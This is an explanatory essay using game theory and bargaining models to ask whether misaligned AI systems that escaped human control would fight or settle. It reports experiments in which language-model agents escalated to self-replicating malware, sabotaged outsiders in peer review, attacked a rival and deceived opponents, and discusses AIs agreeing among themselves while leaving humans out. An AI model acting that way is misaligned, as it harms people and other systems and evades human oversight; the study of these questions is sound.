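# Why Misaligned AI Systems With Different Goals Might Fight Each Other

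## Why war between capable AI systems needs explaining

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many systems interact, points out that most AI safety research concentrates on one system at a time. But several developers are building powerful systems at the same time, and if more than one of these escaped human control, they would have to deal with each other as well as with people. Most of the theory on whether they would fight comes from political scientists, who have studied a very similar question about wars between states.

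Suppose one such system, A, wants to prove as many mathematical theorems as possible, and another, B, wants to preserve data by having every archive copied a thousand times. Neither is hostile to the other, but both run on chips that need electricity, land and cooling, and B cannot use whatever A takes. The details of the two goals hardly matter, because having more resources helps with almost any open-ended goal (one that never counts as finished). Mohseni (2026) adopts this point from earlier writers on AI risk in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. A system that needed only a single warehouse of servers to satisfy its goal would have much less to fight about.

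A further condition is that neither A nor B can overpower the other in a single move. Goldstein sets a similar condition for conflict between AI and humans in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side can crush the other as easily as a person steps on an ant-hill.

### Goals as numbers

Economists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure where an action will lead, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A rational agent, in this technical sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility.

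Suppose A's utility equals the number of data centres it has, and it must choose between a certain 40 and an even chance of 100 or none. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so A gambles. A is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average number of data centres it gets. An agent that preferred the certain 40 would be risk-averse in resources.

Mohseni treats preferences as a summary of what a system reliably does, and "wants" can have the same meaning for A and B. None of this requires an AI system to contain a table of utilities or to feel desire.

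Real agents fall short of this ideal, and foolish ones can blunder into wars. Rulers can also benefit from wars in which others do the dying. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) set both explanations aside and asked the harder question of why agents would still fight when they suffer the losses themselves and take them into account. This is the right case to start from if one expects advanced AI systems to be good at pursuing their goals.

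### What war wastes

Suppose A and B fight over 100 data centres, and the war destroys 20 and leaves A with the other 80 and B with none. If they had instead agreed at the start that A would take 90 and B 10, they would have had 10 more each. However the war ends, if it destroys any data centres, some division of the original 100 would have left both sides with more.

Economists call an outcome inefficient if every party likes it less than some other outcome they could have reached. Costly conflict is inefficient. Fearon stresses that this does not depend on the war being especially destructive or on the winner having misjudged its gains. Even a war with small losses that brings its victor a fortune is inefficient, because the two sides could have transferred the fortune without fighting.

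Both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy something, so why don't they settle beforehand and share what they would save? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle of war.

Conflicting goals alone don't explain why AI systems would go to war. A and B disagree about who should have the electricity because they both want it, but that doesn't yet explain why they would wreck the power stations.

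### The bargaining model

The data-centre example compared a settlement with a war whose result was already known. Before a war, nobody knows who will win, so a settlement has to be better than the gamble of fighting. Fearon compares the two with a very simple model.

Let the whole prize be worth 1. If A and B settle, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the prize, whoever wins. For risk-neutral agents the value of war is then:

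- for A, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, which comes to p − a;
- for B, (1 − p) − b.

A will accept any share above p − a. B will accept any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means any deal in which A's share is below p + b. So both sides prefer a settlement to war whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it is not empty as long as war causes any loss at all.

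Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the prize to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A accepts any share above 0.5, and B accepts any split that leaves A below 0.7, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If they split the prize 60 to 40, each gets 0.1 more than it would by fighting. The two war values add up to 0.8, so a settlement saves the 0.2 that war would destroy.

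The width of the range depends on the costs of war, not on p. Relative strength affects only where the range lies. If A is much stronger, it can demand much more, but B then has a reason to concede more, and the difference in strength does not by itself give either side a reason to fight.

The model also shows that war can be avoided even when one agent expects to gain by it, so this popular explanation for war is not enough. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the prize today. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A prefers war to the status quo. But war would leave B with only 0.3, so B does better by raising A's share to 0.5 and keeping the other 0.5. Powell shows, in a close variant of the model, that B should make the necessary concession however large it is, provided that fighting involves some loss and that each side knows what the other knows.

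Fearon names three assumptions behind the result. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes risk for its own sake. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. He thinks none of these is especially demanding for human states. It is less obvious that they are as safe to assume for AI systems, especially the second. Wanting to stay in office keeps most political leaders cautious, and nobody has selected AI systems for that desire.

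The amounts a and b measure the damage of war relative to what is at stake, so the same wrecked power stations count for a lot in a dispute over one region and for very little in a dispute over everything an AI with an open-ended goal could ever use. In the second dispute, there is still a range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, but it may be thin and therefore easier to miss. If the damage to each side equaled a hundredth of the prize instead of a tenth, A and B would have to find a division between 0.59 and 0.61.

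The other concerns what counts as success. A settlement inside the range is peaceful and wastes nothing, but it can still be a bad deal. Mohseni argues, about humans and AI, that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if bargaining failed, so the weaker party can end up worse off than if the two had never met. If B had owned the entire prize before A appeared, B would lose at least half of it in the peaceful outcome. Explaining why agents would fight doesn't settle whether their peace would be fair, or good for anyone else.

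### Where settlement can fail

If there is nearly always a division that both sides prefer to war, an explanation of war has to identify what stops them from finding it or keeping to it. Fearon offers three explanations. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies them to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system with the full range of human abilities) and extends the list to five.

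- Private information: one side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has reasons not to reveal it honestly.
- Commitment problems: a settlement fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to.
- Indivisible prizes: the thing in dispute comes only in lumps, and no way of handing out the lumps falls inside the bargaining range.
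- Miscoordination: acceptable settlements exist, but each side acts on a mistaken guess about what the other will do.
- Conflict that is not costly to the agents: at least one side likes the fighting, or the other's loss, so much that no settlement is better for everybody.

Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations. States can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and failing that, they can draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did over construction contracts. Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. Even when the prize can't be divided, both sides would do better with a lottery at the right odds than with a war, so the obstacle is a commitment problem, in which the loser of the lottery may refuse to hand over the prize.

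Clifton gives the full classification in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* and argues informally that it is complete for agents who maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible edge cases. It divides the causes of conflict by whether the agents correctly anticipate each other's strategies. If they do, conflict can come from private information that they cannot or will not disclose, from an inability to commit, or from a prize that they can neither divide nor workably allocate by lottery. They might also settle into a pattern of behaviour that is bad for both when a better one is available, though Clifton thinks this unlikely. If they do not anticipate each other correctly, conflict can come from miscoordination. The last cause listed, which Clifton also thinks implausible, is a fear that the other side punishes agents who try to cooperate.

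Conflict that is not costly to the agents falls outside this scheme because it poses no puzzle. In a pure case, an agent might act as though its only aim were to minimise another's utility, or it might prefer punishing forever to accepting second best. Clifton judges such cases unlikely and worries more about milder versions, which he calls conflict-prone preferences. These preferences, such as a degree of spite, shrink the set of settlements an agent prefers to fighting. In the worked example, suppose B's satisfaction at the damage to A offsets half of B's own costs. Then b falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the top of the range drops from 0.7 to 0.65. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but the narrower range makes it easier for the other four causes to lead to war.

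The list gives possible causes, with no estimate of how often any of them would occur. Capable AI systems might also be unusually good at proving what they know and binding themselves to their promises, which would considerably weaken the first two causes.

### War, armed rivalry and races

"Conflict" covers several situations that people often conflate. In open war, A and B attack each other's machines, power supplies or copies. In an armed rivalry, they refrain from attacking, but each puts substantial resources into defences and threats. In a race for unclaimed resources, neither has to attack the other, but rushing causes waste, as when both build shoddy power plants to claim the same empty sites first. All three can be inefficient in the sense defined above. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" broadly enough to include both war and the overfishing of a lake.

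An argument that A and B would avoid open war therefore doesn't show that they would avoid the other two. An armed rivalry can even lead to war. Powell points out that most models leave out spending on arms, and that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year takes more resources than trying to remove the threat. Suppose that guarding the 60–40 split uses up 0.15 of each side's share over the long run. A is left with 0.45 and B with 0.25, less than the 0.5 and 0.3 they would expect from war. If a war would settle the matter and end the need for weapons, both sides now prefer it to their armed peace, although both would like an unarmed peace with the same split better still.

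### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has observed a war between misaligned AI systems. The bargaining range provably exists if the assumptions hold. The claim that real agents miss it for the listed reasons rests partly on further models and partly on the history of states, including the approach to the Second World War, one of Powell's cases. Extending that claim to AI relies on an analogy, which might fail where AI systems differ from states. Clifton suggests that an AI system might give a rival an exact copy of itself to inspect, which no state can do. No state has grown in power as fast as Goldstein thinks AI could.

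Experiments with present AI systems show how those systems behave, but much less about why capable ones would go to war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two experiments from 2024. Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced model kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary nations, and all five models they tested showed some escalation even when peaceful options were available. Those models are now old, and they were playing roles that researchers had written.

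A more recent test comes closer to the case of A and B. In an experiment described in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (Machine, 2026), the AI company Anthropic put several agents on one computer system and told them to convert the same program into different programming languages. The agents did not know about one another at first. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and begun to fight. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that they escalated as far as self-replicating malware. The experimenters gave the agents their incompatible goals, and only a single piece of software was at stake. Still, a mistaken belief about a rival's intentions was enough to start the fighting, and agents that reasoned perfectly about what they knew could also hold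 such a belief.

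## The case that advanced AI systems would settle without fighting

Anthropic's feuding agents fought because they misread one another. An optimist would expect AI systems to make fewer such mistakes as they become more capable. The optimist would also expect software to overcome secrecy and unreliable promises much better than governments do.

### Tools that states don't have

A and B could begin by exchanging copies of themselves. Clifton suggests that each could study the other's copy until it was satisfied it understood what the original had committed to.

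They could also build a new AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a value handshake. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a similar plan in which AGIs read each other's code and adopt a shared utility function. If A and B had agreed on a 60–40 split, the new system would use 60 of every 100 data centres to prove theorems and 40 to copy archives. Once it controlled all the machines, A and B would have no means of breaking the deal.

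They might even agree on a way to pick a winner without fighting a war. In the earlier example, A had a 60 per cent chance of winning. If both sides believe that forecast, they can hold a lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.6 and B everything otherwise. A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war, because the lottery destroys nothing. If they distrusted the forecast, they could simulate the war in detail, or fight over a single remote data centre and treat the result as binding for the other 99. Either way, each side would have to report its strength honestly, and the loser would have to hand over what it lost.

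The strongest form of the argument doesn't depend on any particular one of these tools. Any obstacle to a settlement hurts both A and B, so both have a reason to remove it. An agent that expected to lose a tenth of everything it could ever own in a war would work hard to invent a better method of inspection. More capable agents are more likely to succeed.

People who are otherwise pessimistic about AI find a peaceful settlement plausible. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises the possibility that several AIs would build one successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. The page adds that this should not reassure humans, because the AIs could leave them out of the arrangement.

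### A theorem about conditional promises

The best formal support comes from *A commitment folk theorem* by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010). Its simplest case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is aggressive than if both are. In the version below, each cell gives the expected number of data centres for A, then B.

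| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A attacks** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by attacking. If B holds back, A gets 70 instead of 50, and if B attacks, A gets 40 instead of 20. B's payoffs are the same, so they both attack and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

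If A binds itself to hold back, B attacks and takes 70. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that one-sided promises don't lead to cooperation in this game, but promises that depend on the other side's promises can.

Now let A and B each submit a program that reads the other's program and then attacks or holds back. A's program holds back if B's program is identical to it, and otherwise attacks. B submits the same program, so both hold back and get 50. If B switched to a different program, A's would attack, and B would get 40 by attacking too or 20 by holding back. Neither side can gain by switching, so peace is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

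Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who hire lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. The lawyers respond to each other's type rather than each other's final move. This matters because programs that tried to react to each other's final move could get stuck, like two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices makes both advertisements true.

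Holding back together doesn't always help. In another of their games, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. No pair of fixed choices gives both players more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who relinquishes gives each of them 5 on average.

They can toss the coin without a referee. Each side submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the programs add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3, which becomes 0.3. If the result is below 0.5, A gets the prize. Neither side can tilt the odds as long as the other picks its number at random. Replacing 0.5 with 0.6 gives A a 60% chance, as in the lottery over a predicted war. If the two sides submit different lotteries, their programs fight.

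The general theorem covers any game with two players and a finite number of options. Take any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. Some pair of conditional commitments produces that result in equilibrium. So any efficient outcome that both sides prefer to what they can guarantee alone can be an equilibrium, and nobody has to force them to commit. The proof assumes that:

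- both sides have complete information, which for A and B includes each other's goals and strength;
- each side's commitment can respond to the other's actual commitment;
- every commitment picks a definite action against every possible opposing commitment, and then carries it out without fail;
- the two sides can randomise together.

Kalai and colleagues add that the result extends to more than two players if those punishing a cheat can coordinate. They treat the commitments as mathematical objects and leave open whether anything like them exists in practice. For AI systems, the second and third assumptions are hard to meet. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that reading code is not enough if part of it stays hidden or if its owner can change it afterwards. The first assumption is easier to relax. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton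 prove a similar theorem for agents that can reveal their secrets on agreed conditions.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, not that A and B will reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with programs, two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, since B can get no more than 40 against a program that always attacks. In the fight-or-relinquish game, 5 each is an equilibrium result, but so are 8 for A and 2 for B, the reverse, and 2 each. If A submits a program for the lottery that gives A 8 and B submits one for the lottery that gives B 8, the programs don't match and A and B fight. Incompatible demands can therefore cause a war even between agents that can commit perfectly.

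Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, but they think parties who can talk first will probably pick the same contract, as buyers and sellers do in an estate agent's office. That seems right for houses, where the two sides usually start from a standard form, but it is less clear for A and B, who have no such form for dividing the world's electricity.

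Attempts to write such programs have had mixed results. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the early constructions worked only if the two programs had identical code. Later ones cooperate when they can prove that the other program will reciprocate, which makes them more robust but doesn't remove the risk of exploitation. In a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, each program received its opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

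Language models seem to do better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it, though the results included deception as well as cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily when they played only once. This casts doubt on the idea that intelligence alone would bring peace, but it doesn't count against the theorem, since theory predicts that capable agents will defect when they play once and can't bind themselves.

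### Law and trade

Another argument for peace is based on gains from trade, and it applies even if AIs can't read each other's code. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights and then work and trade within existing institutions, because specialisation and large-scale production leave both sides of a trade better off. He is writing about AIs and humans, but the reasoning also applies to two AI systems of comparable power.

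Both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which is more efficient than humans at every task. It can still gain by paying humans to do other work, because any computing power it spends on that work can't be used to find primes.

For example, suppose A can make either 6 chips or 6 batteries in a day, and B can make either 1 chip or 3 batteries. A gives up one battery for each chip it makes, and B gives up three, so both gain if A sells chips to B for two batteries each. A war would end this trade, which adds to the cost of fighting. If the trade were worth 0.05 of the prize to each side, each side's cost of fighting in the earlier example would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, and the bargaining range would widen from 0.5–0.7 to 0.45–0.75.

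However, trade alone can't protect B in the same example. If A seized B's factory and ran it as well as its own, it would get 6 batteries a day from a site where B makes 3. A prefers trading with B to ignoring B, but it might prefer robbing B to either. Human traders rely on courts and police to prevent robbery. A and B would need an enforcer stronger than both of them, or a stable balance in which each could make robbery worse for the other than trade.

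Goldstein argues that peace among humans depends on fragile institutions and stable balances of power, and he doubts that these would carry over to relations between humans and AI. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that penalties may not deter an AI that already expects humans to switch it off. The same would apply to B if it expected A to destroy it at the first opportunity. According to the announcement of a University of Oxford talk on the rule of law, people need general rules partly because they have limited memories and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

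A defender of the argument could answer that the AIs would enforce the law themselves, since each would fear being the next victim. How well this works depends heavily on the number of AIs. Among a hundred systems of similar strength, a thief would risk punishment from the other 99, but if A and B are the only two, nobody else can step in.

### Why the tools might come too late

Clifton takes the tools of inspection and commitment seriously and still sees three reasons why AGIs might fight.

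Becoming transparent takes time and resources. Suppose that two systems, A and B, can't verify each other's promises, and that each would have to spend six months redesigning itself to make its promises verifiable. If A starts and B spends those months building power stations instead, A could end up too weak to resist B. Both would like to agree to redesign themselves at the same time, but neither can verify the other's promise to do so until the redesign is done.

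Another objection is that AI systems may become able to do harm before they can verify one another. Clifton worries about early systems that could start a destructive conflict but couldn't design a successor or understand a rival's inner workings. Such systems might be little better than humans at solving these problems. Anthropic's feuding agents fit this pattern, though that is only one experiment.

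Both difficulties would arise during a transition and shrink as the systems improved. But a war during that transition could determine who controls most of the resources afterwards. Some improvements could also do harm along the way. Clifton notes that making commitments somewhat more credible could encourage agents to make more threats, and so lead to greater losses.

His remaining reason might never go away. A very complex system's willingness to fight could depend on so many details that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. Even then, the rival might be unable to tell whether it had seen everything. Verification is worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than the war it prevents would waste. In the running example, war wastes 0.2 of the prize, so A and B could devote quite a lot to verification and still be better off. If war wasted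 only 0.02, a much smaller inspection could already use more than it saved.

### When an AI system is not a single agent

This reasoning treats A as one agent with one set of goals. But a large AI system might consist of thousands of copies and specialised parts, and a war might not leave all of them worse off.

Suppose one part of A runs A's defences and decides whether to attack. In peacetime this part controls a tenth of A's resources, but after a war it would control half. Under the 60–40 split, it has 0.06 of the prize. If it starts a war, it can expect half of A's 0.5, or 0.25. A as a whole loses 0.1 by fighting, but the part that makes the decision gains 0.19. Fearon set aside this kind of case for states.

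The objection is much weaker if every part of A wants the same thing. A defence system that cared only about the total number of theorems proved would not want a bigger share of A's resources if that meant fewer theorems overall. Copies of one AI system may well have more similar goals than generals and taxpayers do. The danger comes from parts that care about their own budgets or survival.

Even then, the rest of A could try to buy the defence system off. The rest of A would have 0.54 in peace, so it could raise the defence system's share from 0.06 to 0.3 and still keep 0.3, more than the 0.25 it would have after a war. But the defence system would have to trust the rest of A to keep giving it that share once it had stood down, so the parts of A face the same problem with promises as A and B do. B would also have to work out which part of A decides whether to fight, because a treaty signed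 by the rest of A wouldn't stop the defence system from attacking.

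## Opposed values and scarce resources

Even if A and B each act as a single agent, they can settle only if both prefer some division to war. Whether such a division exists depends on what they want.

### When goals conflict

A and B compete because proving theorems and keeping archives both require machines. Agents with almost any other goal would need them too, if only because computation helps them plan. But two agents have a conflict of interest only if both can use the same resource, there is too little of it for both, and each would still gain from having more.

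AI systems with different goals may also need different parts of the same machine. Suppose system A gets 90 per cent of a data centre's value from its processors and 10 per cent from its disks, and the proportions are reversed for system B. If they split 100 data centres evenly, each gets as much value as it would from 50 whole data centres. If A takes all the processors and B takes all the disks, each gets as much as it would from 90.

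Agents with similar goals can be worse rivals. If A and B each wanted to prove as many theorems as possible itself, they would compete for the same processors. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which researchers told some language-model agents to care about their own survival and reproduction, without telling them to attack anyone. In one run with scarce resources, one of these agents decided that another of its type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it, cutting the victim's health from 20 points to 14. The victim never hit back. A coalition of agents with moral instructions later eliminated the attacker, which had no allies left. This is only one run, but the attack didn't help the attacker survive.

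How much A and B can gain from peace depends on the form of their goals. Suppose war destroys 20 of 100 data centres and gives each side an even chance of taking the remaining 80.

| What the agents want | Even split | War |
|---|---|---|
| Each wants as many data centres as possible | 50 each | 40 each on average |
| Each needs only 10 | Both have enough | Each has an even chance of having enough |
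| A wants as many as possible, and B wants A to have as few as possible | A has 50 | A has 40 on average |

Two agents that want as many data centres as possible both lose when the war destroys 20. If each needs only 10, they have very little to fight over, since 80 are left once both have enough. But if B's only aim is to frustrate A, B would rather fight than accept any deal that A prefers to war, so they have nothing to trade.

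A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it completely. A settlement is much easier to reach if even one agent has a satiable goal. In the running example, B will let A have up to 0.7 of the prize. But if B needs only a tenth, war gives it a 40 per cent chance of getting enough, so it prefers any deal that guarantees a tenth, and A can take up to 0.9.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* applies a similar idea to humans and AI. It compares an AI with unsatisfied wants to a hungry dog, which works for its trainer as long as that's the best way to get food, but is much less helpful if there is spilled food nearby. Similarly, if B's wants can be fully satisfied, A might use fewer resources satisfying them than guarding against B.

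But an agent with a satiable goal can still want a lot of resources. If B fears losing some of its ten data centres to accidents or theft, it may want spares and guards, and there is no obvious point at which more security stops being useful.

Language models have shown both kinds of behaviour. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a simulated landscape with two energy-rich patches and capped the population at 60. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Exploring isn't the same as wanting more, and both models are now old, but the experiment suggests that knowing an AI's surroundings isn't enough to predict how much it will want.

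### Whether only one goal can win

A pessimist might say that satiable goals don't matter, because the dangerous AIs will be insatiable. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils can't both succeed. On this view, each is a mortal threat to the other, and they will fight until only one goal is left.

AIs with opposed goals won't necessarily fight, even though only one of them can have everything. Suppose ten equally strong AIs fight until one is left, and the fighting destroys 30 per cent of all usable resources. Each has a one-in-ten chance of getting the remaining 70 per cent, or an average of 7 per cent. Dividing the resources equally without a war would give each of them 10 per cent. War would be as good as the division only if it destroyed nothing, so anyone who claims that only one goal can win is overlooking the resources that AIs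 could share by not fighting.

The claim would hold for an agent that saw no difference between having 99 per cent of the universe and having none of it. It might also hold if no division of the universe could last. But wanting as many paperclips as possible implies neither condition. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips would prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to a 40 per cent chance of all of it.

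### Spite in the bargaining model

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Such an agent might want to harm everybody, only those who have wronged it, or only members of a particular group.

The bargaining model can include spite. Suppose A values each unit of damage that war does to B as much as s units of its own resources. This raises the value of war to A from p − a to p − a + sb, which is 0.5 + 0.1s in the running example. B isn't spiteful, so it still accepts any deal that leaves A with less than 0.7.

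| s | A accepts any share above | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 |

When s reaches 2, A likes war as much as the best deal B would offer. In general, the range vanishes when s reaches 1 + a/b. If war hurts B ten times as much as it hurts A, an s of only 1.1 is enough. Spite is therefore most dangerous in an agent that can hurt its rival while suffering little harm itself.

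So far, we have assumed that A enjoys only the damage that war does. Macé and colleagues point out that a spiteful agent also finds victory more rewarding, because the loser ends up with less. But such an agent would also enjoy a peaceful deal that left B with little, so B may be able to avoid war by offering A a larger share. Suppose A's utility is its own share minus s times B's share, in both peace and war. If s is 1, war is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to A. A 60–40 settlement is worth the same (0.6 − 0.4), so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.6 to 0.7. However large s becomes, some bargaining range remains as long as B isn't spiteful.

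Now suppose B feels the same way about A. War is worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 to B, and so is the 60–40 settlement. B refuses any deal that gives A more than 0.6, and A refuses any deal that gives it less, so neither can do better by settling than by fighting. Two agents that care only about the gap between them are completely opposed, even though each also wants resources for itself. If their rates of spite differ, no settlement is better than war for both when the product of the two rates is 1 or more.

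A different problem arises when agents are unforgiving, meaning they would rather punish a rival forever than accept less than their preferred settlement. This does no harm if A insists on 60 of the 100 data centres and B is happy with 40, but if B insists on 50, they will fight however destructive the war is. Clifton notes that they behave as if they had bound themselves to incompatible demands, although neither chose to.

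*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) discusses people with sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. If two groups each hold that a holy site must be entirely theirs, no offer of money or land will settle the matter, and each may see any compromise as a betrayal. According to the essay, people also tend to believe a fanatic's threats more readily than his promises, so even a fanatic who wanted a deal might not get one.

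One of its examples is imperial Japan, which treated surrender as unthinkable and held out after losing its navy and air force. It surrendered only after the second atomic bomb, which suggests that people may abandon even a value they call absolute under enough pressure. The essay is about human fanatics and AI systems that serve them, so it is weak evidence about the values of a misaligned AI, but it does show that agents capable of running a modern state can refuse to bargain.

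### How training could produce spite

Developers are unlikely to build a spiteful AI on purpose, but they could reward spite by accident. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 5. This is a mistake if training rewards each agent for its own points, but if training rewards finishing first, it turns a tie into a win by 9 points to 5.

Caspar Oesterheld describes this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Tournaments between AI strategies usually reward entrants for their rank, so when there are only two, whatever helps one hurts the other. In a large tournament, harming a random opponent does little for an entrant's own rank, unless there are only two serious contenders and they can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that spite mattered little in past Prisoner's Dilemma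 tournaments, which offered few ways to harm an opponent without giving up much oneself, but he expects more complex games to offer more of them.

He suggests splitting the strategies into two groups. Each strategy plays only against strategies in the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. No strategy then gains by hurting an opponent, but each meets fewer opponents and the results are less informative.

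Evolutionary theorists have studied the same pressure. In their standard model, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average, so a strategy of paying to harm others dies out. In 2003, Morgan and Steiglitz proposed a different rule, under which a strategy spreads if it beats the opponents it meets. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) gives their equation:

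dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢⱼ − gⱼᵢ) xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the fraction of the population using strategy i, and gᵢⱼ is what strategy i earns against strategy j. The left-hand side is how fast strategy i spreads.

Suppose two peaceful agents earn 5 each when they meet. A harmful agent gives up 1 to make its opponent lose 3, so it earns 4 against a peaceful agent, which earns 2. Two harmful agents earn 1 each. Against any given opponent, a harmful agent earns 1 less than a peaceful one would, so harmful agents die out under the standard rule. Under Morgan and Steiglitz's rule, harmful agents take over the population because they earn 2 more than the peaceful agents they meet, and everybody ends up with 1 instead of 5.

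Their model also allows cases in between, using a number β from 0 to 1 that measures how much an opponent's earnings count against an agent in selection. In this example, harm spreads once β exceeds one third, because the agent loses 1 and gains 3β. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) lists other conditions that can help spite evolve, including prejudice and a tendency to meet agents unlike oneself.

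AI researchers have used purely relative rewards. In one part of *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), two agents played the video game Pong, and whenever one gained a point, the other lost one. But an agent can learn to beat its opponent at Pong without wanting it to lose at anything else. The experiment didn't test for lasting spite. To do that, researchers would have to move the agents to a task where harm no longer brought a reward, and see whether they would give up some of their own reward to cause it.

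Macé and colleagues describe several other ways in which training could favour spite:

- An agent that visibly enjoys hurting others may get its way because rivals expect it to fight. This works only if rivals can observe its preferences.
- An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of taking revenge even when revenge does them no good.
- Agents may learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment. If the threat always works, nobody carries it out during training, so training never corrects its harshness.

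Imitation is a concern because some people hold very harsh views about punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports survey results from 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14 per cent agreed both that people should create hell if it didn't exist and that some people deserve unbearable pain for ever. The essay warns that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable.

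Language models can also sabotage others for no clear benefit. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), fifty language-model agents wrote and reviewed papers, and two groups of five formed rings that could help their own members. Ring members running on the model DeepSeek sabotaged outsiders at 75 per cent of their opportunities, compared with 12 per cent for other reviewers. This could benefit the ring, because a rejected outsider left more room for its members. But ring members told to count only their own papers still sabotaged outsiders 39 per cent of the time. Simple numerical agents with the same goal showed no such effect. The researchers had prompted the models instead of training them to compete, so the most likely explanation is that the models were already biased towards their own group.

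Rivalry may not fade in larger groups. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that raising the number of debating models from 4 to 10 made no significant difference to how competitively they behaved, though a fair judge made them less competitive. Both findings concern how models behave during a contest, which is different from a lasting wish to harm a rival.

### How likely extreme spite is

Clifton thinks pure spite and complete unforgivingness are unlikely, and there are good reasons to agree. Harming others usually uses up resources, so most tasks discourage it. Macé and colleagues note that a general wish to do others serious harm is rare even among humans, who evolved under plenty of competition. An AI trained on rankings might also learn to harm others only when this improves its rank. It would then have no reason to continue if it escaped and nobody was ranking it any more.

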